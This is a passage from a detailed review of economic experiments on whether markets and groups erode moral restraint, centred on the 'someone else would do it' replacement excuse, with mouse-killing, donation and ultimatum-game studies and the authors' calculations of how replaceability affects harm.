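The Zurich traders could not use the replacement excuse, because they bargained in pairs and anyone who refused to deal in the round that counted saved the operation for certain. Bartling and colleagues did not replicate Bonn's larger market, which had seven buyers and nine sellers, so their result does not show whether replaceable traders behave worse.

Repetition cannot explain why more mice died in the larger Bonn market (70%) than in the bilateral one (47.7%), since both lasted ten rounds. The difference also doesn't require a change in willingness to trade. In a pair, one unwilling trader is enough to save the mouse, whereas a willing seller in a larger market can pass over an unwilling buyer and find another. If 69% of traders were willing in each round, as the bilateral death rate implies, and every willing seller could find a willing buyer while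 any remained, a market of that size would produce about 4.6 trades per round on average. The actual figure was 4.9. In this rough calculation, which ignores the falling price, easier matching alone accounts for most of the extra deaths.

The bilateral result is also not entirely settled. No participant in Bonn made the decision about a mouse alone ten times, so the case against the original conclusion relies on an analogy with the Zurich choices about francs and leprosy patients. The analogy is a good one because the numbers match closely. But if Bonn traders had accepted an even split at the rate seen in a typical Zurich round, where 57% would accept 10 francs, about 33% of pairs would have agreed (0.57 × 0.57). That is more than 21.1% but well below the observed 47.7%. The difference may come from the harm, the participants or chance, but bargaining may also have had some effect.

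Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir conclude that neither their data nor the Bonn data support the claim that markets erode moral values, but they concede that they have not shown the opposite. As evidence that some markets may erode them, they cite an earlier experiment of a different kind, in which sellers offered products that differed in the harm they caused. Ziegler and colleagues later found partial erosion in markets with several traders, even though people choosing alone repeated their decision just as often.

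## Markets where buyers can pay more for a less harmful product

A trader in the Bonn or Zurich experiments could avoid doing harm only by giving up the trade. In real markets, people can often pay to avoid harm instead. A shopper can pay more for fair-trade chocolate, and a factory can pay to clean its waste water. Bartling, Weber and Yao built a laboratory market with this option in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015). This is the earlier experiment that Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir cite, and its evidence of moral erosion is modest.

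### Two products and three roles

Bartling, Valero and colleagues (2022) later reused the basic market unchanged and described it in detail in *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior*. Each market has six sellers, five buyers and five third parties, who all keep their roles for 24 periods. In each period, every seller chooses which of two products to offer and sets a price between 0 and 50 points. The harmful product costs nothing to make, and the responsible one costs 10 points. Either product is worth 50 points to a buyer, but each sale of the harmful one takes 60 points from a third party. The buyers enter one after another in random order, look at the offers and buy at most one product each. They cannot tell which seller made which offer, so sellers cannot build a reputation.

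A harmful sale gives the buyer and seller 50 points to divide, but the third party loses 60, so the three together end up 10 points worse off. A responsible sale gives the buyer and seller 40 points to divide and harms nobody.

If a buyer values a point lost by a stranger at θ points of their own, they will prefer the responsible product when 60θ is greater than the difference in price. If sellers pass on their whole extra cost of 10, any buyer with a θ above one sixth should pay it. If sellers absorb part of the cost, a lower θ is enough. Bartling, Weber and Yao found that responsible products sold at a higher price throughout, so consumers who avoided the harm paid more.

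A buyer in this market cannot truthfully use the replacement excuse. The experimenters pair each buyer with one third party in each period, and that person loses points only if that buyer chooses a harmful product. The excuse is more plausible for sellers, because six of them compete for five buyers. If one seller refuses to offer the cheap product, a buyer who wants it can often get it from another.

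In ordinary markets, when one consumer buys less of a harmful product, others usually offset part of the reduction by buying more. *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) shows how this happens in a theoretical model. For example, if somebody stops flying, the fall in demand may make tickets slightly cheaper and lead others to fly more. A consumer who judges by consequences then has less reason to hold back, however much they care about the harm.

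### Market shares in Switzerland and China

The responsible product made up 44% and 48% of purchases in the two original Swiss studies, and 16% in China. When Bartling and colleagues ran the same market again with new participants, the shares were about 50% in Zurich and 15% in Shanghai, a closer replication than most in this literature.

In the new Shanghai sessions, the share of responsible purchases fell by about 0.4 percentage points per period, or roughly nine points over a session. In the new Zurich sessions, it fell by 0.3 points per period, which could be due to chance. The Shanghai decline looks more like gradual erosion than anything in the Zurich experiment with leprosy patients, but, as in Bonn, repetition alone could explain it.

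Bartling, Weber and Yao also asked people to make a similar choice on their own. Ziegler and colleagues report that Swiss consumers made the fair choice 14 percentage points more often alone than in the market, which they call a modest erosion. Whether the difference was statistically significant depended on how the researchers analysed the data. In China, the erosion was slightly greater.

The 14-point gap is about half the 26-point gap between individual choice and the bilateral market in Bonn. It is also less than half the difference between the Swiss and Chinese markets, so the participants' country mattered more than whether they were trading. Some of the 14-point gap could arise without any change in values, because the responsible products may have sold out before the last buyer enters.

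Another concern was that the harm in this market fell on one identifiable person in the room, while pollution and similar harms tend to affect many people slightly. *On the scope of externalities in experimental markets* (Bartling, Valero and Weber, 2019) therefore compared harm to a single participant with harm spread over many. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the experiment as a successful replication and quotes its finding that spreading the harm made only a slight difference. Bartling and Weber had also run the original experiment, so the replication was not independent. In another follow-up, the same three researchers varied consumers' incomes and found that richer consumers bought a larger share of responsible products.

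### Eight minutes of discussion

The 2022 experiments tested whether talking about the harm beforehand would change the market. The first of three studies involved 1,024 students in Zurich and Shanghai. Most of its markets began with an eight-minute electronic chat about how socially appropriate it was to trade the harmful product. In some markets, participants chatted before they knew whether they would be buyers, sellers or third parties. In others, they already knew their roles, and in a third group only buyers and sellers could chat.

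| | Responsible purchases, Zurich | Responsible purchases, Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | about 50% | 15% |
| Everyone talks, roles unknown | 96% | 59% |
| Everyone talks, roles known | 87% | 49% |
| Only buyers and sellers talk | 92% | 37% |

Bartling and colleagues had expected buyers and sellers to use the chat to find excuses for trading the cheaper, more harmful product, especially when the third parties they would harm could not take part. This mostly didn't happen. Even when third parties were excluded, the less harmful product's market share was far higher than in markets without discussion.

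Some of the effect came from having time to think. In an additional condition, participants spent eight minutes privately writing down their views, which also increased responsible purchases. Discussion increased them more than private reflection did in Zurich, but not in Shanghai.

The second study replaced the third parties with a charity that pays farmers in poor countries to plant trees, and discussion still raised the responsible share. It also did so when participants had already traded for several rounds, so experience of a harmful market had not made them unresponsive to moral argument. The third study dropped the words "socially appropriate" from the chat instructions, in case participants had inferred from them what the experimenters wanted to see. The responsible share again rose well above the level without discussion.

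But the benefit disappeared when people could opt out of the chat or leave it early, even though many still joined. Independent raters who read the transcripts found that participants in this condition saw the least advocacy for responsible trading. Most public debate outside the laboratory is also optional, so this is the most discouraging result for anyone planning a campaign.

Bartling and colleagues think that discussion works partly by convincing people that others support responsible trade and will act on it. Their questionnaire results fit this explanation, since beliefs about others changed most in the conditions where behaviour changed most. This belief may have raised *s*, the disutility of breaking a norm. It cannot have worked by making buyers feel less replaceable, because each buyer already had full control over the harm to one person. Sellers who expect buyers to want responsible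 products also have a commercial reason to offer them.

Later evidence is less favourable. Arregui Alegria, Gokmen and van Veldhuizen (2025), in *Public Discourse, Norm Adherence, and Socially Responsible Behavior*, let firms, consumers or both talk before trading. The share of responsible trades rose only slightly when both sides took part, and did not rise when only one side did. They suggest that discussion achieves little among people who put profit ahead of following the norm. Bartling and colleagues caution in *Socially Responsible Behavior*, a University of Zurich press release about the original experiments, that differences in nationality and income, which they did not study, could make it harder for a discussion to produce lasting agreement.

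### Traders who are not students

Almost all of these participants were students. For *Social Norms and Market Behavior*, Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2021) instead recruited 2,576 people through the survey panel of Payback, a German shopping rebate programme. They took part online in late 2018, in markets of roughly 300 sellers and 300 buyers. Each seller had a coupon. If it went unsold, the researchers donated €18 to UNICEF, enough for 50 doses of measles vaccine. If it sold, the buyer received €18 and paid the seller the market price, and UNICEF got nothing.

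Participants first decided whether to enter the market, and those who entered then named a price. In the basic version, 39% entered. The other 61% gave up their chance at a share of the €18.

The replacement excuse was partly true here. A seller who stayed out saved the donation attached to their own coupon, but their would-be buyer might then buy from another seller. Most participants refused to trade, though Riehm and colleagues did not measure whether they had thought about buyers going elsewhere.

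In a second version, traders could make their decision depend on what others did, staying out if at least a certain percentage of the other participants also stayed out and entering otherwise. About 23% chose this option, while 52% refused to enter whatever others did and 24% entered regardless. The researchers then looked for a result consistent with everyone's instructions.

In the calculation, about half of the conditional traders had a threshold of 50% or less for staying out, so the 52% who refused outright were enough to keep them out too. That brought the share staying out to about 63%, which met the threshold of those who had asked for 60% and raised the share to about 70%. The process ended with 75% staying out and 25% entering. Had fewer people refused at the start, the same willingness to follow others could have increased trade. If every conditional trader had entered, the entry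 rate would have been about 47%, higher than in the basic version.

Riehm and colleagues interpret the conditional choices as evidence that people want to conform to a social norm but are unsure what it is. But the replacement excuse would produce much the same behaviour. Someone who thinks "if everybody else is trading, my refusal won't save any vaccines" would also enter only when enough others did. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two motives, because participants can infer both the norm and their chance of being replaced from the number of other traders.

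A third version gave each trader an observer, who could spend up to €3 of their own money to punish the trader for making a deal. Every euro spent took €3 from the trader. Most observers were willing to pay. The threat reduced overall entry to 33%. The drop was mainly among sellers, whose entry rate was 29%, compared with 40% in the basic version. Participants also rated selling a coupon as slightly more immoral than buying one (3.99 versus 3.63 on a seven-point scale).

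Older people and women were more likely to stay out, while education and income had no reliable connection with the decision. About 15% of participants failed a question that checked whether they understood the market, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. A more important limit is that every version was a market, so nobody made a comparable choice alone. The experiment therefore shows that moral restraint is common among traders outside the student population, but not whether the market had weakened it.

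### Evidence from outside experimental markets

Field evidence on markets and morals is scarce and mostly observational. Researchers use experimental games to compare the honesty or generosity of people who already live with different amounts of trade, but they don't assign people's exposure to markets.

The most careful example is *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023), a study of 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland. Some villagers bought and sold for a living, while others in the same village relied largely on hunting, fishing and personal exchange. Comparing people within a village removes the effect of differences between villages, which earlier studies across cultures could not do.

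Punditokraterne's *Apropos Grønland…* (2022), a Danish blog post, quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok's description of the game. Players roll a die in private and earn more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether a particular player has lied, but a group whose reports are too high on average must include some liars. In some versions, a low report benefits another person, who may be a fellow villager or an outsider.

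People who took part in markets behaved more morally towards anonymous others. They also treated villagers and outsiders more alike, whereas people outside the market economy were more moral towards their fellow villagers. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco found that differences in income, upbringing, family ties and religion did not explain the pattern, but they could not rule out every kind of self-selection. Honest people may find it easier to make a living by trading with strangers, in which case honesty would lead to market participation.

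The title of Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post, *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), therefore goes further than this evidence. The post also mentions an Italian study by Baldassarri, which found that people returned lost letters more often in areas where market exchange was dominant. Ensminger and Henrich collected games from a wide range of societies, and the Russell Sage Foundation's summary reports that people from full market economies gave away more money than hunters and gatherers did. Both comparisons are observational as well.

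These findings do not directly contradict the laboratory results, because the studies measure different things. A person could learn from years of trading to be honest with strangers and still accept more harm to a third party when making a deal than when choosing alone. The dice game does not involve a harmful trade, and players cannot excuse a lie by saying that someone else would have told it.

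One experiment randomly varied competition in a real labour market. For *Markets and morality*, Chen and Reinhart hired 180 workers in May 2009 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers, who did not know Tagalog, typed out paragraphs from a Tagalog translation of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. Half were paid for their own accuracy, and the other half competed in a tournament. Afterwards, the workers could donate to charity and answered a moral dilemma about a runaway trolley.

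In one form of the dilemma, five people will die unless the respondent pushes someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Only 13% of the tournament workers would push, compared with 47% of those paid individually. When the respondent could save the five by pulling a lever that diverted the trolley towards one person, 83% of each group would do so. If competition makes people more attached to rules against harming others, it should make the replacement excuse less persuasive, since such rules apply even when refusing would not prevent the harm.

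The results are too uncertain to support that argument, though. Each worker saw only one dilemma, so the footbridge comparison has only about 45 people per group. Among workers from richer countries, competition had the opposite effect on these moral judgements. Donations suggested the opposite effect from the dilemma, since 41% of the tournament workers gave something compared with 51% of the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A hypothetical answer about a trolley is also weak evidence of whether someone would accept money to harm a third party.

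Chen and Reinhart varied competition but not replaceability. The evidence on replaceability in real industries is observational, and not all of it supports the excuse. Ziegler and colleagues cite Vuillemey's research on shipping, which documents how countries competing to register ships have relaxed their rules. In the opioid trade, a spokeswoman for McKesson, once the largest distributor in the United States, denied that the company had influenced how much people consumed. But Alpert and colleagues found that one manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, increased both sales and overdose deaths by marketing OxyContin, so at least one company in that market made a difference of its own. No field experiment appears to have randomly varied whether a person's refusal would prevent the harm. The direct tests of the excuse are laboratory experiments, apart from a survey experiment on flights and food.

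## Groups in which one consent is enough to cause the harm

After the mouse market, Falk and Szech worked with Thomas Neuber to study replaceability without any trading, and published the results in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2020. Participants chose between €10 and the lives of mice, either alone or in a group of eight in which one member's consent was enough to kill all the group's mice. Many real situations have this structure. For example, someone who wants an illegal permit needs only one corrupt official, so each official can reason that a colleague will take the bribe. Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison for his part in hiding the company's losses, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

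In the experiment, 124 people decided alone about one mouse each, and 128 people formed 16 groups of eight. Group members decided at the same time, without seeing one another's choices. Anyone who consented received €10 whatever the others did, and anyone who refused received nothing.

Among people choosing alone, 46.0% consented, compared with 58.6% of group members. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 25 points. The individual condition has the same number of participants and the same result as the one in the 2013 experiment, so the two articles appear to share those participants.

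Every mouse in every group died, compared with 46% of the mice whose fate depended on one person. Most of this difference comes from the rule that one consent is enough, not from the replacement excuse. If group members had consented as often as people choosing alone, all eight would have refused in only 0.54⁸ = 0.7% of groups, so nearly all the mice would still have died.

### When the excuse is true

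A group member is pivotal only if the other seven all refuse. If each of the seven consents independently with probability *q*, the chance of this is (1 − *q*)⁷, so the member's own consent adds 8(1 − *q*)⁷ expected deaths.

| Chance that each other member consents | Chance of being pivotal | Expected deaths added by consenting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 47.8% | 3.8 |
| 0.26 | 12.2% | 1.0 |
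| 0.45 | 1.5% | 0.12 |
| 0.586 (the actual rate) | 0.2% | 0.02 |

When *q* is 0.45, close to the rate among people choosing alone, consenting adds about an eighth of a death on average. A person who judges by consequences then has much less reason to refuse than someone deciding alone about one mouse. When *q* is 0.1, consenting adds 3.8 deaths on average, so the same person should be more reluctant in the group than alone. The expected harm from consenting is the same in both settings when *q* is about 0.26. The excuse is therefore sound only for someone with good reason to expect the others to consent.

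Falk and Szech repeated the experiment in Bonn in 2017, with a €120 donation to the children's cancer charity at stake in each group of eight. In every group, at least two members took the €10, so each of them could truthfully say that the donation would have been lost even if they had refused. Together, they destroyed all 15 donations.

### What participants believed

Right after choosing, group members estimated their own chance of being pivotal. They could earn money for their guess of how many others had consented, but not for this estimate.

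Most participants greatly overestimated their influence. In the mouse experiment, their median estimate of the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome was about 10%, when the real chance was about 0.2%. A 10% chance of deciding the fate of eight mice means 0.8 expected deaths, almost as many as when someone kills one mouse alone. The group therefore gave only a weak excuse to a typical participant who judged the choice by expected deaths, which may be why consent rose by no more than 12.6 points.

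The likelihood of consenting fell by 8.4 percentage points with each additional ten points in a person's estimated chance of being pivotal. Of the seventeen people who guessed that nobody else in their group had consented, only one consented. In the charity version, 58.3% of group members took the money, compared with 39.7% of people choosing alone. The likelihood of taking it fell by about six points with each additional ten points in the estimated chance of being pivotal.

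This relation could also arise if people adjusted their beliefs to excuse what they had done. To check, Falk and Szech compared the charity participants' estimates with those of the 87 outsiders, who earned €2 for an answer within five points of the truth. People looking for an excuse would have estimated a lower chance than the outsiders did, but the participants' average was, if anything, slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant.

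This is good evidence that participants did not distort their beliefs in one direction overall. But it does not rule out that those who took the money understated their influence and those who refused overstated it, so that the errors cancelled out. People may also assume that others are like them. An unscrupulous person would then both consent and expect others to consent, even if the expectation had no effect on the choice.

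From the relation between beliefs and choices, Falk and Szech estimate that only 8.9% of people would kill eight mice for €10 if they were deciding alone, although 46% killed one. The estimate assumes that scruples and beliefs are unrelated. It could be right if people mind killing eight mice far more than killing one, but the 2017 version of Falk and Szech's paper called it plausible that the difference is small. If it is small, much of the relation between beliefs and choices reflects the kind of person who holds each belief. The randomised differences of 12.6 and 18.6 points are safer evidence, as are the later market experiments in which Ziegler and colleagues changed traders' beliefs directly.

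### A self-fulfilling excuse

Each person who consents makes the others less likely to be pivotal, which gives the others a better excuse to consent. Falk and Szech model this with two kinds of people. An estimated 13.6% never consent, and the rest consent if €10 is at least as large as their felt cost of the eight deaths multiplied by their chance of being pivotal. The median felt cost among the rest is about €39.

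The table applies their estimates to a group of eight whose members at first expect nobody else to consent. In each later row, members expect others to consent at the rate that resulted from the row above.

| Expected share of others consenting | Chance of being pivotal | Highest felt cost at which €10 is enough | Resulting share consenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | €10 | 9% |
| 9% | 52% | €19 | 22% |
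| 22% | 17% | €58 | 55% |
| 55% | 0.4% | about €2,850 | 86% |

By the fourth row, everyone except the people who never consent is taking the money, even though nobody's scruples have changed. The few people who would have killed the mice anyway give slightly more scrupulous people an excuse to consent, and their consent gives an excuse to people who are more scrupulous still. The actual share of 58.6% suggests that participants had only partly completed this process, which fits their tendency to overestimate their influence.

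Expectations can also keep harm low. Falk and Szech calculate what would happen if groups of three decided about the eight mice. Such groups could settle where 14% of members consent or where 85.5% do, and members' expectations would be correct in both cases. A third balance, at 65.6%, is unstable because a small change in expectations would move the group towards one of the other two. The mice would die in about 36% of groups at the low level and in nearly all groups at the high level, even though the people and their scruples are the same. In groups of eight, these estimates allow only the high level, because one unscrupulous member is enough to kill the mice and a larger group is more likely to contain one. A more scrupulous population could settle at low harm even in groups of eight.

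The high level is a bad outcome by the participants' own standards. The estimated cost of the eight deaths averages €71 per person, while earnings average €5.86, so the average member ends up about €65 worse off than if everyone had refused. If everyone had followed a rule such as "I don't do that", they would have done better than they did by each calculating correctly.

A surprise second round of the charity experiment tested whether people move towards the high level as they learn. Group members first learned whether anyone had destroyed their donation, and in every group someone had. The share of group members taking the money then rose from 58.3% to 70.8%. Among the 79 people who chose alone in both rounds, the share changed by less than one percentage point. Group members whose estimated chance of being pivotal fell between rounds were more likely to take the money in the second.

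The stable result for people choosing alone suggests that repetition did not cause the rise in the groups. Repetition did affect people deciding alone in Zurich, perhaps because they knew, unlike the Bonn participants, that more rounds were coming. Beliefs alone may not explain the rise in the groups, though. Falk and Szech note that members who had given up €10 for nothing might feel betrayed by the others or want to earn as much as the others did.

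### Deciding one after another

In another version of the charity experiment, 240 people in 30 groups decided in a random order. Each person learned how many earlier members of their group had taken the money. Overall, 72.1% took it, and only two of the 30 donations remained.

Of the 173 people who took the money, 145 did no damage because they already knew that the donation was gone. The other 28 each destroyed a donation that was still intact. They were 32% of the 87 people who faced that choice, a lower share than the 39.7% among people choosing alone. Most people therefore refused when they might be pivotal, but this was not enough to protect the donations. If 68% refuse at each step, a donation survives an eight-person chain only about 5% of the time (0.68⁸).

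The gap between 32% and 95% is the strongest evidence in the article that being pivotal affects what people do. Whether participants found the donation intact depended on their random position and on other people's choices, so scrupulous participants were about as likely as others to find it destroyed. The tendency to assume that others are like oneself therefore cannot explain the gap. But people who found the donation intact also learned that everyone before them had refused, which may have shown them what the group considered right and pressured them to conform.

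The first person in each chain knew nothing about the others, much like members who decided simultaneously. Even so, only 43.3% of first movers took the money, about the same as people choosing alone. They may have hoped to set an example, or disliked being the identifiable person who destroyed the donation. They also overestimated the chance that all seven others would refuse, putting it at 31% on average, when the donation survived for only two (12%) of the 17 first movers who refused. In the second round, 76.7% of first movers took the money.

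### When the harm needs everyone's consent

Under the reverse rule, harm occurs only if everybody agrees to it. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) includes an experiment in which two people chose between a fair and a selfish division of money, and the selfish one took effect only if both chose it. Either could prevent it by refusing, so the excuse that someone else would do it was false.

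In this pair, the selfish outcome occurs only if both people choose it, so a person who cares only about outcomes should choose the same way as alone. If the partner chooses the fair division, the person's own choice changes nothing, and if the partner chooses the selfish one, the person's choice decides the outcome. But people were significantly less generous in pairs than alone, and Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) explains that no individual can be singled out for condemnation when both must be selfish.

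Members of the eight-person groups in Bonn could also share the blame, so some of the 12.6-point increase may come from shared guilt rather than the replacement excuse. Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) found direct evidence of shared guilt when groups of three voted on a moral transgression. The more votes the transgression required, the more people voted for it, even when they knew their own vote would be decisive. The replacement excuse would produce the opposite pattern, because it is most plausible when one vote is enough and unavailable when all three are necessary.

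Brütt, Schram and Sonnemans (2020), in *Endogenous group formation and responsibility diffusion*, compared unanimous votes that differed in what happened if the group failed to agree. One selfish vote was enough to bring about the selfish outcome when that was the default, as in Bonn, but everyone had to vote for it when the generous outcome was the default. When the experimenters formed the groups, members used the group to diffuse responsibility, but less so with repetition, whereas selfishness in the Bonn groups grew in the second round.

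The effect of the voting rule was larger when people could choose whether to join a group. Some joined to diffuse responsibility and others to promote generous decisions. An earlier version of Falk and Szech's paper also found that people tried to diffuse responsibility. When participants could choose the probability that a mouse would die, more than 30% picked an intermediate value, which made them less pivotal. Experiments that assign people to groups may therefore miss part of the problem, because outside the laboratory people can often choose positions in which the excuse is available.

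### When one good deed is enough

In *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2022) studied situations in which one person's good deed is enough to secure a good outcome, as when a single witness reports wrongdoing. In a Hamburg laboratory, 378 participants decided whether to pay €3 so that a recipient with no money would get €5. One payment was enough, and further payments added nothing. Across all rounds, 56% paid when deciding alone, 43% when there were two potential payers and 36% when there were three.

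Here people have an excuse for doing nothing if they expect others to behave well. Campos-Mercade tested this by sorting participants by whether they had paid when alone, then telling them how many people in their new pool had done so. With two potential payers, those who had paid before did so again 69% of the time in pools of mostly ungenerous people and 52% in pools of mostly generous ones. With three, the figures were 60% and 40%. When they decided alone, the pool made no difference. In the Bonn groups, expecting others to behave well had the opposite effect, because it gave people a reason to behave well themselves.

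A group was more likely than a single person to help the recipient when fewer than about five of the six people in a pool were generous. When only one was generous, a group of two was 19 percentage points more likely than a single person to help, and a group of three was 29 points more likely. When all six were generous, a single person was more likely to help than a group of either size, because group members relied on one another.

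Campos-Mercade found a similar turning point, at about 80%, in 80 earlier studies of whether bystanders help someone in need. The victim was more likely to get help from a group in 48 of the studies and from a lone bystander in the other 32. Campos-Mercade warns that chance variation in how often lone bystanders helped would produce some of this pattern by itself.

The Bonn rule has no such turning point, because each added member is another person able to cause the harm. Falk and Szech advise organisations to make individuals responsible for decisions instead of spreading responsibility across a group. Requiring everyone's consent to a harmful act might protect the victims even better. At the 58.6% consent rate from the mouse experiment, all eight members would agree in only 1.4% of groups. Shared guilt would probably raise the consent rate, but it would have to reach about 91% before the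 mice died as often as they did when people chose alone.

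## The excuse tested with and without a social norm

People in the Bonn groups of eight caused harm more often than people choosing alone, but many still refused, even though others could cause it instead. The economists Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir offered a possible explanation in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, which the University of Zurich first circulated in 2017. They argued that the replacement excuse has little effect when people agree that an act is wrong, and more when they share no such norm.

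They tested this with three kinds of game, and in each they varied whether other players could step in. They also asked participants how others would rate the selfish choice. *MORALS & MARKETS* (Schulz, 2018), a student's seminar essay at the University of Passau, describes the games and the direction of the results but gives no figures.

### The three games

In the donation game, a player could take a sum of money or pass it up, in which case a charity received three times as much. One version had a single player. In the other, two more players' decisions could replace the first player's, so passing up the money no longer guaranteed the donation. The share of players who took the money did not differ significantly between the versions. Participants agreed that taking it was inappropriate in both.

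The donation was large enough that the excuse should have tempted many people who judge by consequences. Suppose a person can take €10 or let the charity have €30, and values a euro for the charity at half a euro of their own. Alone, they pass up the money, because the donation is worth €15 to them. If two other people could take the money instead, they should take it once the chance that at least one of the others would do so exceeds one in three. The chance is that high if each of the two would take the money with a probability of only about 18%.

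In the take games, one, two or three players had the chance, in turn, to take money from another player. In half the versions, the victim could retaliate against whoever took it, leaving that person with a net loss. Adding potential takers made the first player more replaceable but did not significantly change how often people took the money, with or without punishment. A large majority thought most others would call taking the money inappropriate.

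Victims punished takers whether or not someone else could have taken the money, so takers could not count on a lighter punishment when they were replaceable. This suggests that victims did not accept the excuse, although they may have wanted revenge regardless of what another player would have done.

The last set of experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. Here the proposer could split the money equally or make an unfair offer. One, two or three responders could then each, in turn, accept or reject the unfair offer. If all of them rejected it, nobody received any money. The selfish choice was to accept a small share rather than give it up to deny the proposer a large one.

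Responders accepted unfair offers more often when more of them could accept. The ratings showed no moral standard against accepting. The increase fits earlier ultimatum games with competing proposers or responders. Ziegler and colleagues note that the competing side in those games ended up with almost nothing.

Without a norm, participants might have agreed that accepting was fine, in which case few should have felt bad about breaking a norm. They might also have disagreed about it, so that some felt very bad and others not at all. An average rating in the middle of the scale can hide this difference, so the spread of the ratings matters too.

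### Rules and consequences

Schulz concludes from the donation game that people follow deontological ethics, which judges the act itself, and so do not use the excuse. Schulz also calls the ultimatum results compatible with this view, because no norm condemned accepting an unfair offer. But someone who cared only about rules, and knew of no rule against accepting, would accept as readily with one responder as with three. Acceptance was higher with three, so some people considered what their refusal would achieve.

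A better description is that the same people may follow a rule where they recognise one and weigh consequences where they don't. This would also reconcile the Zurich results with some of Falk and Szech's evidence that most people reason as utilitarians.

However, it does not remove the conflict with the Bonn charity experiment, where people also took money at a charity's expense, and did so more often in groups than alone. Most people would probably call destroying a donation to children with cancer inappropriate. If a clear norm were enough to block the excuse, being in a group should have made little difference.

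The order of decisions may explain part of the conflict. Members of those Bonn groups chose simultaneously, while players in the Zurich take games moved in sequence. When Falk and Szech had people decide in sequence, the first movers took the money about as often as people choosing alone, even though seven others could still replace them. The comparison is imprecise because there were only 30 first movers, but it suggests that going first may restrain people. Order can't fully explain the Zurich results, since responders in the ultimatum games also moved in sequence and the excuse seemed to affect them.

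### From a clear pattern to a possibility

Bartling and Özdemir became more cautious as the work developed. An early version, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic* (2016), was part of a German economics conference in Augsburg. In the September 2017 abstract, they reported "a clear pattern": participants do not use the excuse if a norm classifies the selfish action as immoral, but without such a norm they are more inclined to act selfishly when they are replaceable. They described the paper as "demonstrating the importance of social norms".

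In the abstract of their 2023 article in *Games and Economic Behavior*, Bartling and Özdemir wrote only that their data "are consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect on behaviour. The change in wording affects the substance of the claim.

| | 2017 abstract | 2023 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a norm | People do not use the excuse | The norm can limit the excuse's impact |
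| Kind of norm | One that classifies the act as immoral | A clear norm of moral conduct |
| Behaviour without a norm | More selfish when replaceable | Not mentioned |
| Strength of the evidence | A clear pattern | Consistent with a possibility |
| What a competitor does | Will step in | Might step in |

Under the later claim, the excuse can still have some effect where a norm exists, and something other than the norm may limit that effect. Even the change from "will" to "might" is useful, because people who refuse a deal rarely know for certain that somebody else will take it.

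The experiments may also have changed. The 2023 abstract refers to "a series of experiments", and the article has a subject code for laboratory studies of individual behaviour that the 2017 version lacked. A reference list for Bartling and Özdemir with entries up to 2023 includes a paper on running experiments in an online labour market. They may have added an online experiment, but a citation and a subject code are weak evidence for this.

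Other researchers have continued to use the firmer claim, without the caution of the 2023 article. Ziegler and colleagues cite that article for the finding that participants do not employ the excuse when a norm condemns the act, which is nearly the wording of the 2017 abstract. Danzer and Holzmann write in *Excuse My Behavior* (2025) that the article showed the excuse had a limited impact "largely due to counteracting social norms". Schulz makes the strongest claim, concluding that the excuse cannot be cited as a reason for moral decay.

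### Whether the norm made the difference

The caution is justified because the experiments varied replaceability within each game, but whether there was a norm against the selfish choice varied only between games. Any other difference between the games could therefore explain why replaceability mattered in one and not in the others.

The games also differ in the harm they involve. Taking money deprives a charity in the donation game and another player in the take games. Accepting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game takes away nothing that anyone already had, and it makes the proposer better off. The harm, if there is one, is that the proposer gets away with being unfair, so the ultimatum game is an odd test of an excuse for harming third parties.

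Refusal also has different effects in the two kinds of game. In the take games, a player who refuses leaves the money with its owner, at least for the moment. In the ultimatum game, a sole responder who refuses destroys the whole sum, including their own share. People who dislike waste therefore have a reason other than selfishness to accept. But this reason is strongest when there is only one responder, so it cannot explain why acceptance increased with the number of responders.

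A better explanation is that many people reject unfair offers to punish the proposer, which is harder when there are other responders. A sole responder can punish with certainty, but the first of three succeeds only if the other two also reject the offer. Rejecting it costs the same but is less likely to work, so a responder who accepts for this reason need not be making an excuse.

In the take games, by contrast, many players may refuse because they do not want to be the one who takes another person's money. Refusing satisfies that wish however many others are waiting. The two games would then produce different results because people refuse for different reasons, whatever norm they report. The norm might be part of those reasons or just a sign of them.

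A stronger test would keep the game the same and randomly vary the strength of the norm. Half of the participants would face a strong norm and half a weak one, and some in each half would be replaceable. If norms limit the excuse, replaceability should increase selfish choices more under the weak norm. Experimenters could not assign a norm as directly as a payment, but they could try to shift it and use ratings to check whether they had succeeded.

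In an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and David Saxler, which Schulz summarises, two players could each earn money by making a trade that cancelled a donation. The payments rose in steps of €2.50 over twelve rounds. The players were called A and B in one condition and "buyer" and "seller" in another, with everything else the same. The market labels lowered the average payment that people required, and fewer people refused at every price.

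The labels may have changed the norm, for example by leading players to think that profit was the accepted aim. Irlenbusch and Saxler did not measure norms separately, so we cannot confirm this from their experiment. Information about other people does not necessarily weaken restraint, since telling players what others had decided in the previous round raised the payment they required. A researcher could combine such labels with Bartling and Özdemir's replacement conditions and measure the norm in each condition.

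In *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, Abellan interprets the earlier results as depending on both norms and people's beliefs about their own influence. Abellan planned an online market for February 2024 with one seller, one third party and one, two or four buyers. A purchase would harm the third party, and each buyer would enter only if the previous ones had declined to buy. This would bring the sequential choices of the take games into a market with repeated rounds. But the design varies only the number of buyers, so it would test the excuse without testing whether norms limit it.

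### How much a null result can rule out
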